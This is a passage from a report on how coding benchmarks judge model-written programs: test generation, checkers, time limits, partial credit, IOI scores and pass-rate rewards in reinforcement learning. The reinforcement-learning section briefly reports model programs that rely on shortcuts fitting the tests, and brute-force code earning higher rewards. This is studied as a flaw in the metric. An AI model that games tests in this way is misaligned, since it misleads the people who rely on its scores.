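For CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues replaced the mutated tests. A language model reads the problem statement, lists mistakes that contestants might make, and writes a generator, a short program that produces inputs of a requested size and type. These inputs can be far longer than the model could write out itself. The validator checks each input, and the model uses its error messages to try again. With an average of 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ has over 80% more problems with high true positive and true negative rates than CodeContests, which averages 101 tests.

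*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach but also tested the validators. For each problem, a model writes three validators and 40 trial inputs, 10 of them valid and 30 that break a rule only slightly. The system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. It then generates three kinds of tests: every possible small input, random and extreme inputs, and inputs that make slow algorithms take as long as possible. For the pair problem, the small inputs would expose B and the slow-algorithm inputs would expose A.

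Zhou and colleagues compared their tests with four earlier collections, including TACO and HardTests, whose makers also used language models. They ran each collection on about 196,000 human submissions to 7,538 problems. Half the submissions were correct according to the official verdicts.

| Tests | Bad programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Agreement with official verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
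| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 72.9% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 79.9% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 80.7% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 81.0% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 91.1% |

All five collections rejected correct programs more often than they accepted bad ones. CodeContests accepted fewer bad programs than three of its successors, but this is little evidence of quality, because tests that reject almost everything also reject bad programs.

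On 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode's verdicts on programs written by language models agreed with the official ones 98.7% of the time. AutoCode accepted 1.3% of the bad programs and rejected 1.2% of the correct ones. Because Codeforces had accepted only a quarter of the programs, nearly 4% of those AutoCode accepted were bad.

Leaving out any one of the three kinds of tests made little difference. The share of bad programs accepted rose from 1.3% to 1.7% without the small inputs, to 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs, and to 1.4% without the slow-algorithm tests. The last increase is within the margin of error, so the other tests must already have caught most of the slow programs.

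### Targeting known wrong programs

All these methods start from the problem statement and try to anticipate mistakes. The alternative is to start from a wrong program that has passed. Codeforces users can do this during contests by "hacking" one another's solutions, which means submitting an input that makes the other program fail. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) automated this process in *CodeHacker* and found about 6,000 submissions in CodeContests+ for which the tests and the official verdict disagreed.

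The system analyzes the code, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected bug, and writes a generator for an input that should break it. An attack counts as successful only if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it and the target program fails. Anyone who has read B's code can spot its mistake and write the list 3, 4 with k = 6 in a few seconds, while finding the same test without the code takes some luck or foresight. Expert programmers checked 600 randomly sampled tests from the system and found all of them valid.

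*AetherCode* collected over 30,000 human solutions, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong ones for every problem. It started with automatically generated tests, then recruited 67 experienced contest programmers to write tests that would catch the wrong programs that still passed. The final tests accepted every correct program in the collection and rejected every wrong one.

This perfect result is less informative than it seems, because the experts could see those same programs when they wrote the tests. A model may make mistakes that none of the collected programs contain. Even if the 20 wrong programs for a problem were a fresh random sample, rejecting all of them would be compatible with missing up to 14% of all wrong programs. *AetherCode* acknowledges that the collected programs might not be enough, and a second team of experienced problem setters reviewed the tests for every problem.

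### Official tests and official judges

Some contests publish their tests. *OJBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used official tests for 232 problems from the ICPC and China's national olympiad, with an average of 32 tests per problem. The team first ran correct submissions on the tests and dropped any problem on which those submissions failed.

They also scored models with increasing numbers of tests, and every model's score fell as the number grew. An extra test cannot turn a rejected program into an accepted one, so scores could only fall or stay the same. Plotting the score against the number of tests can show whether a benchmark has enough of them. If the score is still falling when the last tests are added, some of the accepted programs would probably fail further tests. If it has levelled off, more tests of the same kind would change little, though a new kind might still catch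 incorrect programs.

A benchmark can avoid the problem of missing tests by submitting its programs to the contest site, as CodeElo does. Quan and colleagues list zero false positives among the advantages, since each verdict comes from the site's own tests and checkers.

*AetherCode* objects that Codeforces forbids automated access to its judge and limits how often a user can submit, which makes large experiments slow. Official tests can also contain mistakes. *CodeContests+* mentions an incorrect test from a problem at the 2007 ICPC finals. "Zero false positives" therefore means complete agreement with the official verdict, which is usually the best standard available.

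### Problems with several right answers

Suppose the pair problem required the positions of any one pair that adds up to k. For the list 1, 4, 2, 3 with k = 5, positions 1 and 2 would be correct, and so would positions 3 and 4. A judge that compares the output with a single stored answer would reject one of these correct answers.

Quan and colleagues counted about 30% of problems as being of this kind. Li and colleagues compared the outputs of correct human programs and estimated that about a quarter of the CodeContests validation problems were. On these problems, they checked their model's outputs against the most common human output, and acknowledged that this could underestimate the model. Accepting any output that some human program had produced led to many more false positives.

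Listing all the right answers is rarely practical. A common type of problem asks for an order in which to do n tasks when some must come before others, and there can be as many as n! valid orders. A checker instead tests whether the output satisfies the problem's conditions. For the new pair problem, it confirms that the two positions are different and within the list, and that their numbers add up to k. If a program reports that no pair exists, the checker has to compare that claim with the reference answer.

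OJBench drops such problems, which is safe but leaves out a common type of task. Experts reviewed the checkers for AetherCode, while language models wrote those for CodeContests+ and AutoCode. Model-written checkers can accept wrong outputs or reject unusual but valid ones, so Shi and colleagues' system searches for outputs that expose either error before it uses a checker. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of the problems, mostly difficult ones where checking an answer is itself a hard programming task.

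Formatting causes similar mistakes on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues' judge ignores letter case and accepts decimal numbers that differ from the stored answer by less than 0.00001. In their audit, they found no wrong program that passed because of this leniency. A stricter comparison might reject a program for printing "Yes" where the stored answer is "YES", even if the problem statement allows both.

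### Setting time limits

A loose time limit lets slow programs through, and a tight one rejects correct programs. How difficult the choice is depends on the size of the tests. On a list of 200,000 numbers, C takes 0.40 seconds and A more than half an hour, so any limit from one second to several minutes gives both programs the right verdict. On a list of 5,000, A takes only about 1.25 seconds, and a limit low enough to catch it might also reject a correct program on a busy machine. Adding longer inputs is therefore a better remedy for slow positives than lowering the limit. (Separating a fast accepted program from a slower one takes specially designed inputs.)

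Benchmarks often set their own time limits, which do not always match the contest's. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (2026) describes two examples. LiveCodeBench programs get 6 seconds of processor time per test, whatever the problem. EvalPlus, which adds generated tests to simple benchmarks such as HumanEval, allows one second or four times the reference solution's runtime, whichever is longer.

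Another benchmark, *PROBE* (2026), sets a time limit for each problem and language at three times the slowest reference solution's time on its longest test. This limit is meant only to stop endless loops and extremely slow programs. Acceptance under such a rule is weaker evidence of efficiency than acceptance in a contest, particularly if the tests are small.

Memory limits can also produce false negatives. *Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* compared its own judge with the official EvalPlus judge on 6,048 programs, and the two disagreed on 17. In all 17 cases, the official judge's 4 GB memory limit had made EvalPlus's reference solution fail.

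### Limits for different programming languages

Contest time limits often assume C++, which can make a problem impossible to pass in Python. Suppose a correct C++ program takes 0.2 seconds and the limit is 1 second. A Python version 50 times as slow, as in the PerfArena example, would take 10 seconds, and the judge would reject it even though the algorithm is right.

One remedy is to give slower languages more time. StepFun doubled the limits for Python and Java on its own set of Codeforces problems. According to *Step 3.5 Flash*, the model solved 86.1% of the problems in C++, 81.5% in Python and 77.1% in Java. In the example above, a doubled limit would still be far too short for Python, so some of the gap may come from correct programs that ran out of time. But Java usually runs much faster than standard Python, and the model did worst in Java with the same doubled limit, so its skill in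 each language must matter too.

OJBench's results also vary between programming languages. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 46.1% of the problems in C++ and 33.3% in Python, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 26.0% in both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, scored higher in Python (17.8%) than in C++ (10.4%). A score from a single language can therefore favour one model over another for reasons unrelated to finding the right algorithm.

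*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a different approach, which the AI company Reflection used for its Beam model's training tasks. For tasks whose time limits might be too strict, the company generated a Python reference solution and restricted a task to C++ if that solution took abnormally long. About 70% of the tasks remained available in Python. A benchmark could apply the same rule, but its Python and C++ scores would then cover different problems, so a fair comparison would have to use only the problems available in both languages.

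If the right limit is uncertain, a benchmark can report results for several. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) scores programs for one group of hard problems at 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. A judge needs to run each program only once, with the longest limit, and record its times, because a correct output counts at every limit the program meets. If two models swap ranks between the 2-second and 5-second limits, their order depends on the limit as well as on the models.

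### A short audit

Anyone who builds a benchmark, or has access to its tests, can check its verdicts in five steps:

1. Run several known correct programs on every problem, in each language the benchmark allows. If the judge rejects one, look for an invalid test, a missing checker or a limit that is too tight.
2. Run known bad programs, and calculate the true negative rate separately for wrong programs and slow ones. If there are no real submissions to use, write a simple slow solution and introduce small errors into a correct one, such as replacing < with ≤. Zhou and colleagues used altered programs like these to choose judging programs for interactive problems, in which the judge and the submission exchange messages.
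3. Compare the largest test for each problem with the largest input the statement allows. Flag any problem that has fewer than five tests or the same expected output for all of them.
4. Read a random sample of the model's accepted programs, one per problem, and a sample of its rejected ones. Report what share of each sample had the wrong verdict, and keep wrong programs separate from slow ones.
5. Score the models again with a random half of the tests, and then with the time limits halved and doubled. If the ranking changes, publish the alternative scores alongside the main one.

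## Giving partial credit: test-case pass rates and subtask points

Even with perfect tests, acceptance scores both A's slow algorithm and B's misplaced line as 0. Benchmarks use partial credit to distinguish between such failures. They either count the tests each program passes or award points for groups of tests, as the IOI does.

### The formula

Hendrycks and colleagues scored APPS with a measure they called test case average:

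test case average = (1/P) × the sum, over all problems p, of (tests passed on p) / Cₚ

P is the number of problems, and Cₚ is the number of tests for problem p. The formula calculates the share of tests each program passes and then averages these shares. The four programs for the pair problem pass 70%, 50%, 100% and 100% of the tests, so their mean pass rate is 80%, while their acceptance rate is 50%.

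An accepted program counts as 1 under both measures. The average pass rate therefore can't be lower than the acceptance rate, and the whole difference comes from failed programs:

average pass rate = acceptance rate + (1 − acceptance rate) × average pass rate of the failed programs

A and B average 60%, which gives 50% + 50% × 60% = 80%.

The names of these measures vary, so a "pass rate" given without a formula could be either the average pass rate or the acceptance rate. *SpecCoder* (2026) calls the average pass rate AvgPassRatio. *ReCUBE* (2026), a benchmark for writing code that fits into a larger project, calls it the average pass rate and also reports a "strict pass rate", which is the acceptance rate.

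### Averaging by problem or pooling all tests

Another way to compute a pass rate is to pool the tests, dividing the total number passed by the total number in the benchmark. Suppose a benchmark consists of the pair problem, with 10 tests, and another problem with 40, and two models each write one program per problem.

| Model | Pair problem | Other problem | Averaged by problem | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
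| X | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 62.5% | 40% |
| Y | 2 of 10 | 36 of 40 | 55% | 76% |

X leads if the benchmark averages by problem, and Y leads by a wide margin if it pools the tests. Pooling gives every test the same weight, so the problem with 40 tests counts four times as much as the pair problem. In APPS, some problems have only two tests, so a problem with 40 would count 20 times as much. Averaging by problem is usually better because the number of tests is a poor measure of a problem's importance, but it gives one lucky answer on a two-test problem half the credit for that problem.

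Pooling all test results gives the same pass rate as averaging each program's pass rate when every program has the same number of tests. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025), which has models turn legal text into code, pools its results, but averaging would give the same rate because each paragraph of law has the same 21 tests.

Benchmark designers also have to decide whether to count programs that don't compile. *Compiling Large Multi-Modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (2026) reports one average over the applications that compile and another over all applications, counting the rest as 0. The second average equals the first multiplied by the share of applications that compile. If half of a model's programs compile and those pass 80% of their tests, the model scores 80% on the first average and 40% on the second. Leaving out the failures raises a model's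 score if the programs for its hardest problems are the ones that fail to compile, so a benchmark should count them as 0.

### Credit for guessing

If a problem asks a yes-or-no question and the right answer is NO in half of the tests, a program that always prints NO passes about 50% of them, but the judge never accepts it. If a fifth of a benchmark's problems were like this, such programs would have an average pass rate of 10% without solving any problem. GPT-Neo, the best model in the first APPS results, had an average pass rate of 10.15%.

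One remedy is to put several questions in each test. With ten independent questions per test, a program that always prints NO would pass only about one test in a thousand.

Another is to subtract the free credit. *CoreCodeBench* (2025), in which models complete or repair code in existing projects, does this because some tests pass before the model has changed anything. It calculates

adjusted pass rate = (tests passed − free tests) / (all tests − free tests)

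A contest benchmark could subtract the number of tests that the best constant answer passes from both a program's passes and the total. If NO is right in 10 of 20 tests, a program that always prints NO would score 0, and one that passes 15 tests would score 50% instead of 75%. A program that passes only 8 would score −20%, so the scoring rule has to specify whether to keep negative scores.

Partial credit makes more sense when the tests check separate things. *ReCUBE* justifies its average pass rate on the grounds that each test exercises the code in a different context. A program that works in seven out of ten contexts might be useful in those seven. In a contest problem, all the tests check the same task on different inputs, and a program that passes some of them may do so for a poor reason.

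### Why a judge must run every test

A judge that stops at the first failure can't supply a pass rate. B passes test 1 and fails test 2, so the judge would not run the other eight tests, and B's pass rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. A passes the first seven tests and fails test 8, so its pass rate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Counting the tests passed before the first failure does not solve this, because the score depends on the order of the tests. B would get 10% in the current order and 50% if the five tests it passes came first.

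Even when an olympiad gives partial credit, a benchmark that submits programs to its official judge may get points but no test-case pass rate. The *Qualification contest rules* on olympiads.ru allow the judge to skip tests that cannot affect a contestant's score. Under the BOI 2026 rules, contestants at the Baltic Olympiad in Informatics see only one outcome for each group of tests, and if the group fails, this is the outcome of the first failed test.

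### The first APPS results

When Hendrycks and colleagues published APPS in 2021, models solved so few of its problems that strict accuracy, their name for the acceptance rate, could miss real improvement. They therefore added a more lenient measure, the test case average. In their results below, each cell gives the test case average followed by strict accuracy, both in percent. The number after each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

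| Model | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 5.64 / 1.00 | 6.93 / 0.33 | 4.37 / 0.00 | 6.16 / 0.40 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 7.40 / 1.30 | 9.11 / 0.70 | 5.05 / 0.00 | 7.96 / 0.68 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 14.68 / 3.90 | 9.85 / 0.57 | 6.54 / 0.00 | 10.15 / 1.12 |
| GPT-3 175B | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.21 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.06 |

GPT-3 did worst despite its size, but it saw only two worked examples in its prompt, while the other models had trained on APPS problems. About 59% of its programs for introductory problems had syntax errors. Excluding them would have raised its test case average on these problems from 0.57% to about 1.4%.

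Every model had a strict accuracy of zero on the competition problems, but the models could still be ranked by test case average. On the 3,000 interview problems, GPT-Neo had a higher test case average than the larger GPT-2 model (9.85% to 9.11%) but a lower strict accuracy (0.57% to 0.70%), solving about 17 problems to GPT-2's 21. A difference of four problems is too small to show that GPT-2 was better at solving them. GPT-Neo's higher test case average is also hard to interpret, because 94% of it came from programs that failed at least one test.

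The measures also ranked the difficulty levels differently. Both GPT-2 models passed a larger share of tests on the interview problems than on the easier introductory ones, but solved a smaller share of the interview problems. Perhaps the interview problems had more tests that a wrong program could pass.

Extra attempts raise the test case average just as they raise pass@k. When Hendrycks and colleagues took the best of five programs for each problem, GPT-Neo's average on introductory problems rose from 14.7% to 19.9%. The smallest GPT-2 model averaged 10.75% over all problems with five attempts, more than the larger GPT-2's 7.96% with one. On interview problems, the larger GPT-2 with five attempts beat GPT-Neo in both test case average (13.84% to 13.19%) and strict accuracy (1.03% to 0.80%), so the two measures no longer ranked the models differently.

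Hendrycks and colleagues thought researchers might use only strict accuracy once models were good enough. Some papers, including *SpecCoder* and *ReCUBE*, still report both strict accuracy and the average test-case pass rate. But the average pass rate adds little information for strong models. If the judge accepts 98% of a model's programs and the rest pass 60% of their tests on average, the average pass rate is 99.2%. Raising the failed programs' average to 80% would add only 0.4 points.

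An average pass rate also needs a margin of error. The standard error formula for acceptance assumes that every problem scores 0 or 1, so it does not apply to pass rates. *SpecCoder* uses bootstrapping, which works for both. This method draws a new set of problems at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. *SpecCoder* does this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the confidence interval.

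### How subtasks work

An olympiad problem's subtasks usually correspond to easier versions of it, such as one with short lists. Under the 2026 rules of the IOI, a submission's score for a subtask is its lowest score on any test in that subtask. A contestant's final score for the subtask is the best from all their submissions, and the scores for the subtasks add up to the task's score:

task score = the sum, over all subtasks, of the highest score that any submission earns on that subtask

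For most subtasks, a solution must pass every test to earn any points. Some tasks also give partial points for an answer that is valid but not the best possible, and the score for the subtask is then the lowest score on any of its tests.

Suppose tests 1 to 7 of the pair problem, which use lists of up to 5,000 numbers, are worth 40 points, and tests 8 to 10 are worth 60.

| Program | Acceptance | Pass rate | Subtask points |
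|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 70% | 40 |
| B | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| D | 1 | 100% | 100 |
| Mean | 50% | 80% | 60 |

A earns 40 points because it fully solves the problem for short lists. B has a fast algorithm but fails at least one test in each group, so it earns no points. Subtask points reward a complete solution to an easier version of the problem, but not a nearly correct program whose mistake shows up in every group, even if the mistake is easy to fix.

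The pass rate counts every correct output, however the program arrived at it, so it depends heavily on the mix of tests. If the organisers added ten more lists of 200,000 numbers, A's pass rate would fall from 70% to 35%, but A would still earn 40 subtask points. Subtasks also remove most of the reward for guessing. A program that always prints NO earns no points for a group with at least one test whose answer is YES.

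However, the points depend on how the organisers divide the problem. Suppose they split the 60-point group and give 20 points for long lists with an odd k. No whole number is half of an odd k, so B's mistake can't occur there. If tests 8 and 10 are of this kind, B earns 20 points instead of 0 with the same code.

A contestant who submitted both A and B would then have 60 points, more than either program earns alone. Kattis' *EGOI 2026 Kvaltävling*, the rules of a Swedish qualifying contest, gives the example of a problem with two groups of tests, worth 40 and 60 points. If one submission solves the first group and another solves the second, the contestant gets the full 100 points, even though neither submission would be accepted under all-or-nothing judging.

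### Results at the IOI

According to the IOI's statistics, 330 contestants competed for up to 600 points in 2025, and 28 won gold medals, which required at least 438.30 points. Several groups have since run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the 2025 tasks.

Samadi and colleagues scored 446.75, which would have placed 26th, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a method called GenCluster. The model wrote 5,000 programs for each of the 39 subtasks. The system ran them on 100 generated inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. The model then compared programs from different clusters in pairs, and the system submitted programs from the clusters that won most often, up to the limit of 50 per task. Choosing the 50 at random from the same programs would have scored 300.10, almost 150 points less.

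*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports 439.28 points, just above the gold threshold, with up to 2,000 generated programs per subtask. It says 507.66 is possible with up to 5,000. OpenAI's system scored 533.29 at the 2025 contest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*, the system competed in an online track under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, and finished behind only five of them. The best human scored 591.23.

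An Nvidia system scored more than any human contestant on the tasks of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues report a score of 535.4 points in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, compared with a gold threshold of 361.12. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, according to Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system ran during the contest, before the tasks became public, in the same two five-hour sessions, with no internet access, at most 50 submissions per task and at most one submission a minute. The IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the official ranking.

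The system used a method called GenCorrect, which works in five rounds:

1. The model writes 200 programs for a task. The system discards those that don't compile, picks ten that differ from one another, and submits them.
2. The judge returns a score for each subtask. The system records the best score so far on each one.
3. In the next round, the model sees these scores and a few of the earlier programs, and chooses one unsolved subtask to work on.
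4. In the last round, the model writes 1,000 programs instead of 200. The system runs them on 100 generated inputs, ranks them with a scoring script that the model has written, and submits the top ten.

The model wrote up to 1,800 programs per task and submitted 50. It used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors at once. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

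Luck can also affect the score in a single contest. Five later runs with the standard method, which generates 200 programs per round, averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest run would have scored just below the human winner.

Points from different years are not directly comparable. The gold threshold fell by 77 points between 2025 and 2026, and the winning human score fell by 93, probably because the 2026 tasks were harder. The threshold also depends on how other contestants score, since roughly the top twelfth receive gold.

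### Why fifty submissions score higher than one sample

A contest total measures the best results from many submissions, whereas pass@1 measures how often a single program solves a whole problem, so the two can differ widely. Suppose half of a model's programs for the pair problem solve the 40-point subtask, and 10% solve both that and the 60-point subtask. A single program earns 0.5 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 26 points on average, and pass@1 is 10%. With 50 independent submissions, the model almost certainly solves the easier subtask and has a 99.5% chance of solving the harder one, so it averages about 99.7 points.

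*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) used the stricter measure on 89 IOI problems from 2010 to 2024, counting any score below 100 as a failure. OpenAI's o4-mini had a pass@1 of 6.48% and a pass@5 of 14.77%. Neither figure measures how many points the model would have earned. A model that scored 90 on each of six tasks would earn 540 of 600 points but have a pass@1 of zero.

The number of submissions affects the score even when subtask scoring stays the same. OpenAI's o1-ioi, a model specialised for the 2024 IOI, scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362.14 with 10,000, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Only the higher score was enough for a gold medal.

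Partial credit can also change which model ranks first. Ficek and colleagues compared two Nvidia models, the small Nano-CC and the much larger Ultra-CC, on the 2025 tasks.

| Submissions per task | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no selection | 291 | 304 |
| 10 (one GenCorrect round) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| 50 (five GenCorrect rounds) | 468.2 | 502.0 |

Ultra-CC led after one submission, trailed after 10, and finished well ahead after 50. Its late gains probably came from better use of the judge's feedback as well as from the extra attempts. A single-submission score would not have predicted the size of its final lead.

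For the 2026 contest, Nvidia accepted a lower single-sample score to get a higher total. It compressed Ultra-CC, which made the model write text 3.7 times as fast but cut its average for a single program on the 2025 tasks from 59.4% of the points to 52.8%. The extra speed let the model write many more programs within the five hours.

Comparisons with people can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 one attempt at each of three IOI tasks and found an advantage over human contestants on only one. But the contestants had five hours and up to 50 submissions per task, so the comparison probably understates what the model could do under contest rules.

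Subtask scoring can work with a single submission per task. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard covering 18 tasks from three years of the contest, scores only the final program for each task. Models can compile their code and run their own tests but get no feedback from the official judge. These scores are still not equivalent to single-sample scores, because a model can revise its program many times before it finishes.

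On October 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 100%, so their final programs passed every test on all 18 tasks. Partial credit and acceptance give the same result at 100%, but a lower average does not show how many tasks a model solved. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.06%, so it lost about 89 points across the 18 tasks. It might have failed one task almost completely or lost about five points on each.

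## Whether a higher pass rate means a program is closer to correct

Partial credit assumes that a program is closer to correct if it passes more tests. "Closer" could mean that the program gives right answers on a larger share of inputs, which the pass rate estimates directly for inputs like those in the tests. It could also mean that the program needs fewer changes before the judge accepts it. Program A is closer in the first sense, but program B is closer in the second because it needs only one line moved. The second sense is the relevant one for measuring how near a model is to solving a problem.

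### What the pass rate adds

The pass rate is most useful when models solve almost none of the problems, as on the competition problems in APPS. It also distinguishes a program that mishandles only empty lists, and might pass 39 of 40 tests, from one that crashes on every input.

Partial credit also gives more information about each problem. With ten tests, a pass rate can take eleven values instead of the two possible for acceptance. At an acceptance rate of 50%, acceptance scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 across problems. If pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 40% smaller, and acceptance would need almost three times as many problems to match it. This extra precision helps distinguish models only if the gap between their average scores shrinks by a smaller percentage than the standard error does.

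### Why a worse program can pass more tests

Ten tests rarely provide ten separate pieces of evidence. Tests 8, 9 and 10 of the pair problem all use long lists, so A fails all three for the same reason. If the results of ten tests have an average pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of about 1.8 independent tests (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

Most tests are also easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, used the open model Qwen3-8B to write programs for contest problems and called a test easy if more than 80% of the programs passed it. Over nine-tenths of the tests were easy on 53% of the problems in the TACO collection, 58% in CodeContests and 57% in PrimeIntellect. On such a problem, two programs that pass all the easy tests have pass rates within 10 points of each other, even if one passes every hard test and the other passes none. Brute-force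 programs benefit most from a surplus of easy tests, because they pass every test with a small input.

### The pass rate as a training reward

Researchers have studied the pass rate most closely in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for each problem, each program gets a score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write programs with above-average rewards. A binary reward is 1 for an accepted program and 0 for any other, while a pass-rate reward is the program's pass rate.

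When all of a model's programs for a problem fail, the model learns nothing from a binary reward, because they all get the same score. A pass-rate reward still ranks those programs, so it should help on hard problems.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested this on three open models with two training algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which adjust rewards differently. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the programs for the same problem from each program's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other programs for that problem and does not divide. Each run had 768 training steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem. All other settings stayed the same.

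The table shows the final scores, in percent, on 403 test problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode, with the binary reward first and the pass-rate reward second.

| Model | Algorithm | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
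| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek model trained with the pass-rate reward took a clear early lead, but the version trained with the binary reward caught up. The two versions also solved largely the same problems. On 97% of the 3,521 training problems, either both versions solved the problem at least once or both failed every time.

Binary reward has the higher pass@16 in all four comparisons, but by only seven to nine problems. The binary version of the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate version did not, and missed 8 that the pass-rate version solved. If each of those 23 problems were equally likely to favour either version, a split at least this favourable to the binary version would occur about 11% of the time. The four comparisons also share their test problems, so they are not independent. The results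 are good evidence against a large benefit from the pass-rate reward, but weak evidence that it does harm.

The early lead was smaller with RLOO, and Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. Suppose one of 16 programs passes 60% of its tests and the other 15 pass 50%. The standard deviation is tiny, so GRPO gives the better program an adjusted reward of about 3.9. It would give the same reward to an accepted program if the other 15 passed no tests. With RLOO, the adjusted reward would be 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

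Two refinements did not help the DeepSeek model either. Giving harder tests more weight gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 steps and the binary reward afterwards resulted in 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the binary reward throughout.

### Repairable programs and wrong approaches

Li, Liu and colleagues found at least three different pass rates in 77.5% of the groups of 16 programs whose rewards differed at all. They therefore ruled out one possible explanation, that the two rewards are almost identical because programs tend to pass either all their tests or none.

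They then checked whether the pass-rate reward moved the model towards correct programs. They took 392 problems on which all 16 programs from an early version of the DeepSeek model had failed, and obtained a correct solution to each from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They made one small training update based on the failed programs and measured whether the model had become more likely to write the correct solution. In most cases, the probability hardly changed, but it rose clearly when they added a correct program to the 16. When they tested the failed programs one at a time, some raised the probability and others lowered it, so their effects largely cancelled out.

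To find out why, they had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct solution and classify it as repairable or fundamentally wrong. Repairable programs were close to the correct solution and needed only small fixes. Fundamentally wrong programs used a different algorithm, relied on shortcuts that happened to fit the tests, or were too slow. On 116 of the 318 problems that had both kinds of failure (36.5%), a fundamentally wrong program had a higher pass rate than any repairable one.

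In one problem, a program is given a grid of whole numbers and must produce a new grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12,345. One of the model's programs multiplied all the numbers together and divided the product by each entry in turn. This works on small grids, but the product of 100,000 nine-digit numbers has up to 900,000 digits, and the program would have to divide it 100,000 times. It passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program was closer to the intended method but contained a logical error and passed fewer tests. The brute-force program therefore received the higher pass-rate reward, as A would if compared with B.

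The 36.5% shows that the pass rate is unreliable, but not that it is useless. On the other 202 problems (63.5%), the best repairable program did at least as well as the best fundamentally wrong one. That 63.5% can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because it counts ties as successes and because whichever kind has more programs has more chances to include the best one.

On 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%), at least one fundamentally wrong program had an above-average pass rate and at least one repairable program had a below-average one, so training pushed these programs in the wrong direction. With 16 programs per problem, this can happen even if the pass rate ranks most of them sensibly.

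All these figures depend on a language model's judgement. The instructions to DeepSeek-R1 included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced that judgement, so Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the sorting with other instructions and with a second model, GPT-5.4. The share of problems on which a fundamentally wrong program scored higher stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. Without the pass rate in the instructions, it was 37.4% for DeepSeek-R1 and 34.4% for GPT-5.4. The 57.4% figure was much less stable and fell as low as 21.5%.

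The repetition does not show that the labels are right, because both models could make the same mistakes. Comparing each program to a single correct solution could also cause errors. If the reference for the pair problem were D, which uses a hash table, the model might label a program that uses sorting and has one small bug as fundamentally wrong because its algorithm is different. A more direct check would be to repair the programs and measure how much of each had to change.

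### Giving rare successes more weight

Wang and colleagues argue that the pass-rate reward is weak because it treats all tests equally. Their example has 100 easy tests, which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20% pass. A program that passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones has a higher pass rate (82%) than one that passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones (50%), although only the second makes progress on the hard tests.

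Weighting each test by its difficulty is not enough. With weights of 0.15 for an easy test and 0.67 for a hard one, the first program still leads by 13.5 to 10.85, because there are so many easy tests. The training method that Wang and colleagues propose, VeRPO, therefore also divides by the number of similar tests:

weight of test j = exp(−2ρⱼ) / Nⱼ

Here ρⱼ is the share of the model's programs that pass test j, and Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar ρ. The numerator is about seven times as large for a test that no program passes as for one that every program passes, and the denominator divides the weight among similar tests. The weights become 0.0015 and 0.067, and the second program now leads, 0.41 to 0.135.

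The rule does not correct every misleading pass rate. For the four programs in the pair problem, it gives A about 39% of the total weight and B about 29%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but A still ranks above B. The rule keeps large numbers of easy tests from dominating the score, but it does not measure how easy a program would be to repair.

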